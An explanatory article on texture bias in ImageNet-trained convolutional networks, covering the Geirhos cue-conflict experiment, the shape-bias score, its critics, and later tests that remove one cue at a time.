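# Texture bias in ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, and whether texture is a shortcut or a valid cue

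## What are texture and shape to an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "Indian elephant". In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made a picture that combined a cat's shape with an elephant's skin texture. People called it a cat. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, gave Indian elephant a probability of 63.9%, and its top three answers included no cats. For the unaltered cat photograph, it had given tabby cat 71.1%. Researchers call this preference for texture over shape "texture bias", and they still disagree about how to measure it and whether it is a fault.

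### ImageNet and the networks that learn from it

ResNet-50's list of names came from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs under 21,841 headings. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that "a model trained on ImageNet" usually means one trained on the 2012 edition of an annual competition that drew on the collection. That edition has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training photographs, with between 732 and 1,300 in each class.

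*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the dataset. They searched for each class name on image search engines, in several languages, and paid online workers to vote on whether each photograph contained the named object. A hand check of 1,500 test images found five labelling errors. Each photograph has exactly one label. For 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of the classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the final list has 120 breeds, more than a tenth of all classes. Dogs share one body plan, so a classifier that knew only the general form of a dog could not tell these breeds apart.

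The classifiers are mostly convolutional neural networks, which take a picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The first layer slides a set of small filters over the grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its own weights and adds up the products, and the layer sets negative totals to zero. Each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map, with high values where the picture matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. The next layer applies its filters to these maps instead of the pixels, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers build on the maps before them in the same way. Between some layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which halves the width and height of the maps. VGG-19, from 2014, has 16 convolutional and five pooling layers. The last layers of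 the network turn the final maps into 1,000 scores, one per class, and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

A filter uses the same weights at every position. If it responds to wrinkled skin, it does so in any corner of the picture.

The receptive field of a unit (one cell in a feature map) is the patch of the original picture that can affect its value. In VGG-19 this patch is 3 pixels wide in the first layer and 5 in the second. It grows faster after each pooling step, because neighbouring cells then correspond to patches further apart in the picture. By the last convolutional layer it is 252 pixels wide, more than the 224 pixels of the network's usual input. The architecture therefore allows the network to relate a cat's ears to its tail, though training may or may not lead it to do so.

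Training starts from random weights. After each small batch of labelled photographs, the training program adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers were. The usual classification loss on one photograph is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.11 at *p* = 0.9. It depends only on *p*, not on which features the network used. If grey wrinkled skin fills most of the photographs labelled "Indian elephant" and few of the others, a filter for that skin lowers the loss. Once the filter has pushed *p* close to 1, also detecting trunks and legs can lower the loss very little. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a general property of such training, which picks up any feature that separates the classes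 in the dataset and doesn't teach the network what a realistic example looks like.

### Why ordinary test scores do not settle it

You can't tell from a high test score which cue a network uses. A cue is a property of the pictured object or scene, such as its colour or outline. Engineers usually shuffle their images and set some aside for testing before training begins. A test on those images is an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test. The images are new to the network, but they come from the same source as the training images and share its regularities. An o.o.d. ("out of distribution") test uses images that differ systematically from the training images.

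The 2020 paper gives a toy example in which a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout (the i.i.d. test), but its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared in other places (the o.o.d. test), because it had learned their positions. A convolutional network would not have learned this rule, since it applies the same filters everywhere in the picture. Classifying by shape would have worked on both tests. The paper calls a rule that works only on the i.i.d. test a shortcut.

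Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same gap with handwritten digits. They trained three convolutional networks, each of which scored 99.5% on ordinary test digits. They then tested the networks on negatives, which swap light and dark but preserve a digit's shape. The network trained only on ordinary digits scored 28.3%. A network that had also trained on negatives scored 99.5%, and one that had trained on negatives with deliberately wrong labels scored 0%. Negatives are an out-of-distribution test only for the network trained without them, so the other two scores mostly reflect the training. Still, accuracy on ordinary digits did not reveal the differences between the three networks.

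The cat with elephant skin is an o.o.d. image too. No such animal is in the training photographs.

### Texture, global shape and local shape

In their 2018 paper, Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region with stationary statistics, meaning statistics that stay the same from one part of the region to another. In a close-up of elephant hide, for example, the average brightness, the share of edges at each angle and the spacing of the wrinkles are about the same in any small window of the image. In a photograph of a whole elephant, they change as the window moves from sky to ear to leg.

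Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already turned this idea into a computation in 2015. They fed a texture to VGG-19 and, for each pair of filters *i* and *j* in a layer, multiplied the two feature maps cell by cell and added up the products:

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ *F*ⱼₖ

Here *F*ᵢₖ is the response of filter *i* at position *k*. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table *G* (a Gram matrix) records which patterns occur together but not where. To check that these tables capture a texture, the researchers started from random noise and altered its pixels until its tables matched those of a source image. Matching only the lowest layer produced an image close to noise, but matching every layer up to the fourth pooling step produced one almost indistinguishable from the natural source texture.

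Under this definition, many bottles side by side are a texture, because a window wide enough to hold several of them contains much the same thing wherever it stops. A single bottle is not, because a window sliding across it passes from background to glass to label. The 2018 paper describes the change from one bottle to many with a phrase from later work by Gatys's group: "things" become "stuff". The paper's texture images were patches of skin or fur for animals, but for man-made objects they were often pictures of many copies of the object, so a "bottle texture" of that sort is full of bottle outlines.

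Shape also has more than one meaning. The silhouette is an object's outer contour alone. Geirhos and colleagues use "shape" more broadly, to include the contours inside the outline that describe the object's three-dimensional form. In this debate, global shape means the overall form of an object together with the arrangement of its parts. Local shape is the form of one small part, such as an ear or a wheel rim, that a viewer can make out without the rest. A unit with a narrow receptive field can respond to a wheel rim, but to register that two rims sit below a car body, a network needs units with a wide field or a later step that preserves the rims' positions.

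There is no sharp boundary between local shape and texture. Fur consists of hairs, and each hair has a shape. Many bottles seen together can count as a texture instead of as separate objects, but no particular number of bottles or size of image window marks the change. So when a network classifies an image correctly from a small patch, one researcher can credit texture and another local shape, and both may be applying the definitions correctly. Texture is much easier to distinguish from *global* shape, because scrambling an object's parts destroys its global shape but can preserve its texture.

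### The shape hypothesis and the texture hypothesis

The usual account before 2018 was that convolutional networks recognize objects by their shape. In this account, early layers respond to edges, middle layers combine edges into parts of familiar objects, and later layers, as Yann LeCun and colleagues put it in 2015, "detect objects as combinations of these parts". The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte wrote that year that high-level units seem to learn the shapes that occur in natural images. Geirhos and colleagues, who quote both, named this account the shape hypothesis.

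Two findings support the idea that image classifiers rely on shape, but neither shows that they use global shape. Visualisations of a network's upper layers often show object parts, but a part is local shape, and a network could detect wheels and windows without registering how they fit together. In 2017 Samuel Ritter and colleagues reported that networks grouped unfamiliar objects by shape rather than by colour. Their experiment set shape against colour only, and Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, suggest that the preference for shape may have come from that limited choice.

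The rival account, the texture hypothesis, holds that these networks rely more on objects' textures than on their global shapes to recognise them. Several findings pointed to this. Networks still classified photographs correctly after researchers turned the images into textures, destroying their overall layout. They did badly on sketches, which keep shape but drop texture, though they may have failed only because sketches are very unlike the training images. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built networks with receptive fields limited to 9, 17 or 33 pixels, too narrow to relate distant parts of an object, and these networks were surprisingly accurate on ImageNet.

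Brendel and Bethge's result is probably the most telling of these, but it shows only that small patches carry enough information to recover many of ImageNet's labels. An ordinary network, with receptive fields as wide as the image, might still recover them in some other way. A 33-pixel patch can also contain local shape, not just texture. Deciding between the hypotheses required images in which texture and global shape matched different classes.

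### What children do with a new word

The comparison with people goes back to research on children. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones asked which properties of an object children attend to when they first hear its name. Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012), who later repeated the procedure with a Border Collie, describe the design in *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*. The experimenters showed two- and three-year-olds, and adults, a U-shaped wooden object about five centimetres wide and called it a "dax". Both the object and the word were new to the participants, so past experience with either could not influence their answers. With the dax still in view, the experimenters held out two more objects and asked which was also a dax. Some of these objects differed from the first in shape, some in size, and some in surface, which was cloth or sponge.

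Children and adults extended an object's name to other objects of the same shape, even when the size or texture was different. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias.

Later reviews support the finding, with qualifications. In *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson, Linda Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the original sample was too small by today's standards, but they consider the effect robust after thirty years of further work. *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, a meta-analysis of 71 studies, also found a robust overall effect, but with strong signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the published one. Nearly all of the studies tested English-speaking children, and their results varied widely, with about 95% of the variation reflecting differences between studies rather than sampling chance.

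One of the qualifications bears directly on a cat with elephant skin. According to Kucker and colleagues, three-year-olds learning English go by shape alone when an object looks like an artefact. If the object has eyes or shoes, which suggest an animal, they extend its name only to things that match it in several respects, including texture. Not every animal that learns words defaults to shape, either. Gable, a Border Collie, chose by size in ten out of ten trials after ten minutes with an object called a "dax", and leaned towards texture after 39 days with it, though this result comes from a single dog.

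The 1988 result concerns the first guess about what a new word applies to, not recognition in general. People go on to learn much more about cups and cats than their shape. Tartaglini and colleagues list other differences between that experiment and the test for networks. The children handled unfamiliar objects whose texture stopped at the object's edge. The networks had to assign pictures to familiar classes, and in those pictures the borrowed texture covered the background as well as the animal.

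## What did the cue-conflict experiment find?

The cat with elephant skin is one of 1,280 pictures that Geirhos and colleagues made by putting the texture of one photograph onto the object in another. Ten people and four networks named what each picture showed, and the researchers counted how often the answer matched the shape and how often it matched the texture. They presented the work at ICLR 2019, a leading machine-learning conference, and other groups have since reused the pictures and the scoring method.

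### The source photographs

The experiment used 16 everyday categories: five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, oven, clock, bottle, knife and keyboard). The researchers collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten per category, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. Most came from an image search for the category's name plus "white background" or "texture".

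The four networks were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are much finer than the 16 categories, so the researchers mapped the networks' predictions to those categories using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. For example, "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

The researchers replaced any photograph that at least one of the four networks misclassified. This made the conflict pictures easier to interpret, because if a network can't recognise a close-up of elephant skin, its failure to answer "elephant" for an elephant-skinned cat doesn't show which cue it relies on. The rule also guaranteed the networks a perfect score on the unaltered photographs, so that score is not a finding. The researchers did not filter the photographs by whether people could recognise them.

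### What the participants did

Each trial lasted 2.2 seconds. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds to fix the participant's gaze, the picture followed for 200 milliseconds, and then a patch of strong visual noise covered it for another 200. The participant had the remaining 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons, one per category, in a four-by-four grid. (An older version of the paper gives 300 milliseconds for the picture in its main text. Its own appendix gives 200, as does the current version throughout, and only 200 fits the stated length of a trial.)

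The noise was meant to make the comparison fairer. In human vision, later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones, while these networks pass signals only forward. Covering the picture with noise soon after it appears leaves the brain less time for this feedback.

Participants first practised on 320 ordinary photographs, with a beep after each wrong answer. Those who went on to the conflict pictures were told to click the category they saw and to guess if unsure. The instructions added, "There is no right or wrong answer, we are interested in your subjective impression." Participants could earn up to €5 extra for accuracy in the tests that had a correct answer, but there was no bonus for the conflict pictures. Ninety-seven people took part in the nine experiments, each in only one.

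### Five tests without a conflict

Before testing images with conflicting cues, the researchers tested images with some cues removed. They turned the 160 object photographs into greyscale images, silhouettes (a solid black object on white) and edge drawings made by a standard edge-detection program. They also tested the 48 texture photographs on their own. Five or ten people took each test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would score about 6%.

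| Test | What the image keeps | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | everything | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Greyscale | shape and texture | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Silhouette | outline only | 44 | 49 | 48 | 54 | 75 |
| Edges | contours without surface | 40 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 87 |
| Texture | surface without the whole object | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

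Removing colour hardly affected accuracy. Without texture, the networks lost about half their accuracy on silhouettes and more on edge drawings, where the oldest network, AlexNet, did best and the newest, ResNet-50, did worst. People were much more accurate than the networks on both.

Geirhos and colleagues did not think this settled the matter, although it looks like good evidence for the texture hypothesis. As with the sketches in earlier studies, the images may have looked too unlike the training photographs. An edge drawing is mostly blank, with no shading or colour, and any of those differences could have lowered the score. Silhouettes also drop the contours inside the outline, which the researchers count as part of an object's shape. That is probably one reason people did worse on silhouettes than on edge drawings.

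The networks also classified silhouettes with accuracy well above chance, so they must have used some information about shape, even if only local shape.

### Making the conflict pictures

The researchers built images in which shape and texture indicate different categories, so that neither cue was missing. They used style transfer, a method that Leon Gatys and colleagues published in 2016 as an extension of their work on texture. A program adjusts an image's pixels to match two photographs as closely as possible. It matches the texture photograph's Gram matrices, which record which patterns occur together, and the object photograph's feature maps in one of the network's higher layers. Feature maps also record positions, so combining a photograph of a cat with one of elephant skin produces an image with the cat's layout and the skin's surface statistics.

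The researchers made pictures for 1,280 of the 7,680 possible pairings of an object with a texture, which a participant could get through in one 47-minute session. They made five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. In 16 of these category pairings the two categories are the same, as when a bicycle has a bicycle texture. Those 80 pictures contain no conflict, so the researchers left them out of the analysis and used the other 1,200.

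### The shape-bias score

Let *S* be the number of conflict pictures for which the answer names the shape category, and *T* the number for which it names the texture category. Then

shape bias = *S* / (*S* + *T*)

A shape-bias score of 100% means that every answer matching either the shape or the texture category matched the shape. Below 50%, texture answers outnumber shape answers, and researchers call the network texture-biased. The score shares its name with the shape bias that psychologists found in children learning new words, but it measures something different.

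People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks classified images by texture more often than by shape.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran the same test on a ResNet-50 that they had trained themselves. Of the 1,200 pictures, it named the shape category for 11.7% (about 140) and the texture category for 48.4% (about 580). Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. The score leaves out the other 480 or so pictures, about 40% of the set, for which the network named a category that was neither, such as "truck" for an elephant-skinned cat.

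Because the score is a ratio, it does not show how many pictures were left out because the network named neither the shape nor the texture category. Hermann and colleagues also tested two versions of AlexNet trained on ImageNet in different ways. The two versions had almost identical shape biases, at 29.8% and 29.9%, but one named the shape or the texture category for 58.7% of the pictures and the other for only 42.1%.

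People also gave answers that matched neither category. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial share of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks. The 95.9% is therefore the share of shape answers among people's answers that matched either category, not the share of pictures they recognised.

The scores also vary between copies of the same network. The figures for AlexNet and VGG-16 came from versions built with Caffe, an older software library. According to Hermann and colleagues, the original team later reported 25.3% for AlexNet and 9.2% for VGG-16 using versions built with PyTorch, a newer library. ResNet-50 stayed at 22.1%, so the gap between AlexNet and ResNet-50 shrank from about 21 points to about 3. The differences among the four networks therefore deserve little weight, but the gap between networks and people remains in every version.

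### Checks on the result

People might have answered by shape only because they assumed that was the task. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues showed the same pictures to two more groups of ten. The group told to ignore textures answered almost exactly as the first group did. The group told to ignore shapes and click the texture category still showed a substantial shape bias, and its median response time rose from 828 to 942 milliseconds. The researchers concluded that people use shape by default and find it extremely hard not to.

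When Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the texture group's results, they found that participants had named the correct texture category only 14.2% of the time. People had recognised 90% of the texture photographs in the earlier test, so style transfer may have made many of the textures unrecognisable to them. If so, part of the human preference for shape comes from how the images were made, and the 95.9% overstates how often people would choose shape over a texture they could recognise. The style-transfer program also uses features from a network trained on ImageNet, which are not necessarily the features people use.

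A second check used a simpler method than style transfer. The researchers cut each object's silhouette out of a texture photograph and left the surroundings white. They showed 160 of these pictures to 32 new participants, who again preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker than with style transfer. Geirhos and colleagues found these pictures much harder to interpret because they don't separate shape from texture cleanly. A car outline filled with rows of bottles, for example, still contains recognisable bottles. They described the results as largely in line with the main experiment. That is fair for the direction of the biases, but the size of the networks' bias clearly depended on how the pictures were made.

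A very deep network (ResNet-152), a very wide one (DenseNet-121) and a very compact one (SqueezeNet) also had the texture bias found in the four original networks. So did a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different large photo collection.

### An independent test with filled silhouettes

In December 2018, within weeks of the first paper's release, a separate group, Baker, Lu and colleagues, published a similar experiment in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They took 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of man-made objects, and filled each with the surface of something else. The images included a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, a camel with zebra stripes and an otter with the surface of a speedometer. They gave the images to VGG-19, which had to choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

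VGG-19's first choice was the shape class for five of the 40 pictures, the texture class for four, and neither for the other 31. These counts give a shape bias of 56%, slightly above the 50% that would mean no preference, but nine pictures are far too few to support a conclusion. The test was also stricter than the 16-category version because the network had to pick the exact class.

To use all 40 pictures, Baker and colleagues compared the probabilities that VGG-19 gave to each picture's shape class and texture class. The texture class had the higher probability for 23 pictures and the shape class for 17. Forty tosses of a fair coin would often come out at least that uneven.

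The totals combine very different results for animals and man-made objects. The shape class was more probable than the texture class for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only three of the 20 animals. The average probability of the shape class was 17.9% for the objects and 1.75% for the animals, while the texture class averaged between 3% and 4% in both groups. Baker and colleagues considered several explanations. A sofa can come in any pattern but a leopard's fur varies little, so training may teach a network to discount texture for man-made things. Animals also change their outline as they move. The network may also use only local shape, which identifies a hammer by its claw but does little to tell one four-legged animal from another.

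They leaned towards the local-shape explanation after further tests with VGG-19 and AlexNet. The images in these tests had a recognisable shape but little or no normal texture:

- For 20 photographs of glass figurines, neither network's first choice was ever right. VGG-19's first choice for a glass goose was "web site". It had the right class among its top five for two figurines, and AlexNet for none.
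- For 40 outline drawings, neither network's first choice was ever right either. The right class was among VGG-19's top five twice and AlexNet's once.
- For 40 black silhouettes, VGG-19 had the right class among its top five for 20 and AlexNet for 15.

When the researchers recolored the silhouettes without changing their shapes, the score fell from 20 to seven for white on black and to nine for red on white. This supports the earlier worry that a network can fail on silhouettes and edge drawings because of how they look, regardless of what it has learned about shape.

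The last test compared local with global shape. The researchers took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly and made two versions of each. One rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall form but kept most of the local contours. The other kept the overall form but gave the outline a sawtooth edge. VGG-19 still had the right class among its top five for five of the six scrambled silhouettes, but for none of the jagged ones, which it гuessed were poodles and curly-coated retrievers, among other things. People showed the opposite pattern, recognising 23% of the scrambled objects and 92% of the jagged ones when given one second to look.

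The contrast is striking, but it comes from six images and one network. The sawtooth edge removes the original contours but also adds a new local pattern, apparently one that resembles curly fur, so VGG-19 may have failed on the jagged silhouettes partly because it was responding to something like texture. The result for the scrambled silhouettes is easier to interpret and fits the idea that VGG-19 mostly used local contours.

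### What the two groups concluded

Baker and colleagues wrote that surface texture "appears to be an equally strong cue for recognition as shape", which matches the split of 23 to 17. They also wrote that networks trained for object recognition do not appear to represent global shape at all, which is a lot to conclude from these tests. They doubted that different training would teach networks to represent it, but left the question open. In 2023 the same group wrote in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* that the networks "classified based on texture" when the two cues conflicted, a stronger claim that the original counts do not support.

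Geirhos and colleagues presented texture bias as their main finding. In their abstract, they call the networks "strongly biased towards recognising textures rather than shapes" and describe the strategies of networks and people as "fundamentally different". They saw this difference as a problem for neuroscience, where researchers use such networks as models of human object recognition.

The cue-conflict experiment gives good evidence that standard networks, unlike people, choose texture more often than shape when style transfer makes the two conflict. This shows which cue the networks prefer, but the researchers concluded that machine recognition "overly relies on object textures". Reliance is a different property, measured by how much accuracy falls when a cue is removed. The paper's evidence on reliance comes from images without their normal texture. The networks did badly on silhouettes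 and edge drawings, but the researchers did not consider those results decisive. They also took a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet and tested it on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy in which the style of a random painting replaces each image's texture. The right class was among its top five for 16.4% of those pictures, against 92.9% on ImageNet. The painted pictures also look unlike photographs, so the loss of texture may not explain all of the drop. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the experiment, partly because it forces a choice between conflicting cues.

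Geirhos and colleagues were confident that the texture bias came from ImageNet's photographs and not from the network's design, because a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet relied more on shape than texture. They were more careful about calling the bias a shortcut. They wrote that networks trained on ImageNet "may be taking a 'shortcut'" by focusing on local textures, since a network that can classify the photographs by texture doesn't need to learn much else.

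## Does the cue-conflict score show what a network relies on?

A shape-bias score depends on the test images as well as on the network. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 21.4% on the cue-conflict images but 66.3%, with no further training, when the area around each object is white. Critics argue that the images favour texture, that the textures contain pieces of shape, that the answer icons may have steered people towards shape, and that the score is a poor summary of the answers. Some have built their own tests, whose results partly contradict one another.

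### Texture fills the background

Style transfer spreads a texture over the whole picture. When a picture of a cat is given the texture of elephant skin, the skin covers the background as well as the cat, while the cat's shape takes up only part of the picture. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours texture, because a convolutional network adds up local evidence from every position and the texture is present at all of them.

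Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, had already measured how much this kind of imbalance matters. They first made synthetic images from a triangle, a square, a plus sign, three textures and four coloured circles. Each class was a pair of these features on a black background, and they trained a small network, ResNet-18, to tell five classes apart. They then showed it pairs that combined features from two classes, such as a plus sign from one and a blue circle from another, and recorded which class it predicted.

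The network's preference for a feature rose with the number of pixels the feature covered, whether it was a shape, a texture or a colour. Swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features also swapped the preferences. The network had a weaker preference for a feature that varied within its class, resembled a feature of another class, or was missing from some of its class's training images. Wolff and Wolff summarise this as signal minus noise, with pixel count as the signal and these three factors as the noise.

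They then altered the original cue-conflict images but kept the network the same. The table gives their results for ResNet-50. The last column is the share of images for which the network named either the shape or the texture category.

| Change to the pictures | Shape bias | Named either cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| Object in front of a landscape | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| Object on a plain background | 66.3% | 66.3% |
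| Plain background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% |
| Plain background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% |

Shrinking an object favors shape over texture because its textured area falls with the square of its size, while the length of its contours falls only in proportion to its size. The figure for the smallest objects is less reliable than the others, because the network's answer matched neither cue for more than half of those pictures. The definition of shape signal is also inconsistent, since it is a number of pixels in the synthetic images and a length of contour in the cue-conflict ones. But it is hard to dispute the main result, that whether ResNet-50 falls above or below the 50% line depends on how much texture the experimenter puts in the picture.

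Tartaglini and colleagues got a similar result with a test closer to the one for children. They faded the background texture to white in steps and checked whether the network's internal features for each picture were closer to those for a picture with the same shape or one with the same texture. Every network they tried chose shape more often as the background faded. The standard ResNet-50 went from choosing shape 2% of the time to slightly over half the time. A ResNet-50 with random weights also leaned towards shape, probably because the two matching shapes overlapped pixel for pixel. But the trained networks still chose shape more often than texture when the researchers moved the objects to random positions. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), masking the background raises an ordinary network's score about as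 much as training on stylised images does.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier tests on filled silhouettes, where the background was plain and texture still did well. Wolff and Wolff, like Tartaglini and colleagues, attribute this to the loss of contours inside the object, such as a cat's eyes and the line of its legs. Style transfer keeps these contours, but filling a silhouette with a cut-out erases them. The cut-out may also bring in recognisable parts of another object.

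But the background cannot explain the gap between networks and people. People saw the same pictures, with texture covering the whole image, and 95.9% of their shape-or-texture answers named the shape. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have trouble separating an object from its surroundings. If so, the original score reflected a real difference between networks and people, but that difference has as much to do with finding the object as with its surface texture.

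### Stylised textures contain pieces of shape

The texture in these images is whatever the style-transfer program copied from the texture photograph, which can include contours. Burgert and colleagues give the example of a boat with the texture of chairs. If outlines of chair parts remain in the picture, a network that answers "chair" may be responding to local shape, but the score still counts the answer as texture.

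Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether style transfer cleanly separates shape from texture. They ranked classes by how well ImageNet-trained networks recognised them by shape in cue-conflict images, and again by texture. They then compared both rankings with the networks' accuracy on silhouettes, which keep only global shape, and on edge drawings, which they used to represent local shape. If style transfer did separate the cues cleanly, the shape ranking would match accuracy on both kinds of image and the texture ranking would match neither. Instead, the shape ranking mainly matched accuracy on the edge drawings, and the texture ranking also correlated with accuracy on the shape images. This evidence is indirect, since some classes may be easier than others in any form, but it fits how the cue-conflict images look.

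If textures carry local shape, the texture side of the score covers more than surface pattern. Unlike people, the networks still preferred that mixture of surface pattern and small parts to the shape of the whole object.

### The icons and the people

Participants in the original experiment answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed both the cat and the elephant skin, been unsure which to report, and taken the icons as a hint to report the shape. Burgert and colleagues raise the same concern and used written names instead in their own experiment, but it contained no conflict pictures, so it doesn't show how much the icons mattered. The 2018 group that had to report textures also answered with the icons, so the icons may also help explain why it had difficulty ignoring shape.

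Kim and colleagues showed 22 people example photographs of each category, then asked them to name both the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images. The participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. This supports the earlier suspicion that people often answered by shape because they did not recognise the texture, whatever the icons looked like.

### What the ratio leaves out

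Kim and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict score can show which cue a network leans towards but not how strongly it uses either. In their example, one network names the shape category for 8% of the pictures and the texture category for 2%, while another names the shape for 80% and the texture for 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the second network recognises both cues ten times as often. A network's shape bias can also rise when it gets worse at recognising textures and no better at recognising shapes.

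The choice of 16 categories also affects the counts. The original scoring ignored ImageNet classes outside those categories, so if a network ranked "rabbit" first and "cat" second for the picture of the cat, its answer counted as "cat". Kim and colleagues found that under such a restriction, convolutional networks on average named the shape class for 20% of the cue-conflict pictures and the texture class for 30%. With all 1,000 classes available, the figures were 4% and 21%. The restriction has a fair defence, since people also had only 16 options, but it means that many of the answers behind the score are not the ones the network would normally have given.

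### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues, who presented their work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, concluded that conflict was the wrong way to measure reliance. A network may choose texture in a conflict because the texture is more conspicuous in that picture, and still depend on shape to classify ordinary photographs. They proposed to weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and see how much accuracy falls. They used two transformations for each of three cues:

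| Cue weakened | Transformation | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Patch shuffle | cuts the picture into a grid of squares and rearranges them |
| Shape | Patch rotation | leaves each square in its place but turns it |
| Texture | Bilateral filter | averages nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths surfaces and keeps strong edges |
| Texture | Gaussian blur | averages nearby pixels, edges included |
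| Colour | Greyscale | removes colour |
| Colour | Channel shuffle | swaps the red, green and blue values |

The researchers used four standard image measures to check that each transformation had its intended effect. Two measure fine detail, as a proxy for texture, and two measure how closely the edges match the original's. By these measures, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while Gaussian blur left 35% of the texture and 66% of the shape. Shuffling a six-by-six grid left all of the texture and 18% of the shape.

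The comparison with people used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Most were the ones about which a ResNet-50 was most confident. Each photograph came in five versions: unaltered, shuffled in a three-by-three grid (to remove global shape), shuffled in a six-by-six grid (to remove local shape), smoothed with the bilateral filter, and greyscale. Twenty people took part, and nobody saw the same photograph twice. As in 2018, each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask. Participants then chose from 16 category names in alphabetical order, or clicked "not clear".

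The networks saw the same pictures. The researchers added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category, and counted an answer as correct if the total for the right category was more than half. The table shows the accuracy of people and networks on these pictures as a percentage of their accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
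|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network. ViT is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. CLIP ViT is a transformer trained on 400 million captioned pictures.

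The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three quarters without local shape. The modern version has the same architecture, but it trained for 600 passes through the data instead of 100, on photographs that were distorted, blended, pasted together or partly erased. It kept more than twice as much accuracy without local shape. CLIP's results were closest to people's. Modern training did not help every design. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24% of its accuracy without local shape.

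The result does not depend on the rule that the right category must get more than half the probability. When the researchers counted the most probable category instead, the basic ResNet-50 scored 88% without global shape, 36% without local shape and 84% without texture. The result depends somewhat on the choice of photographs, because pictures that a ResNet-50 classifies with high confidence may contain several good cues at once. On the full ImageNet test with all 1,000 classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of classes. Classes that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall.

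Shuffling also creates straight edges where the squares meet, which could confuse even a network that does not rely on shape. To test this, Burgert and colleagues copied the grid lines from shuffled pictures onto unshuffled ones. With a four-by-four grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 81% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 55% with the real shuffle. With an eight-by-eight grid, it kept 54% and 7%. So between two fifths and a half of the loss from shuffling appears even with every square in place. Some of that loss occurs because the lines interrupt contours and so remove shape information, but some is probably due to the lines themselves. The paper does not report this control for the six-by-six grid in the main experiment, so the 28% likely overstates how much the network depends on local shape.

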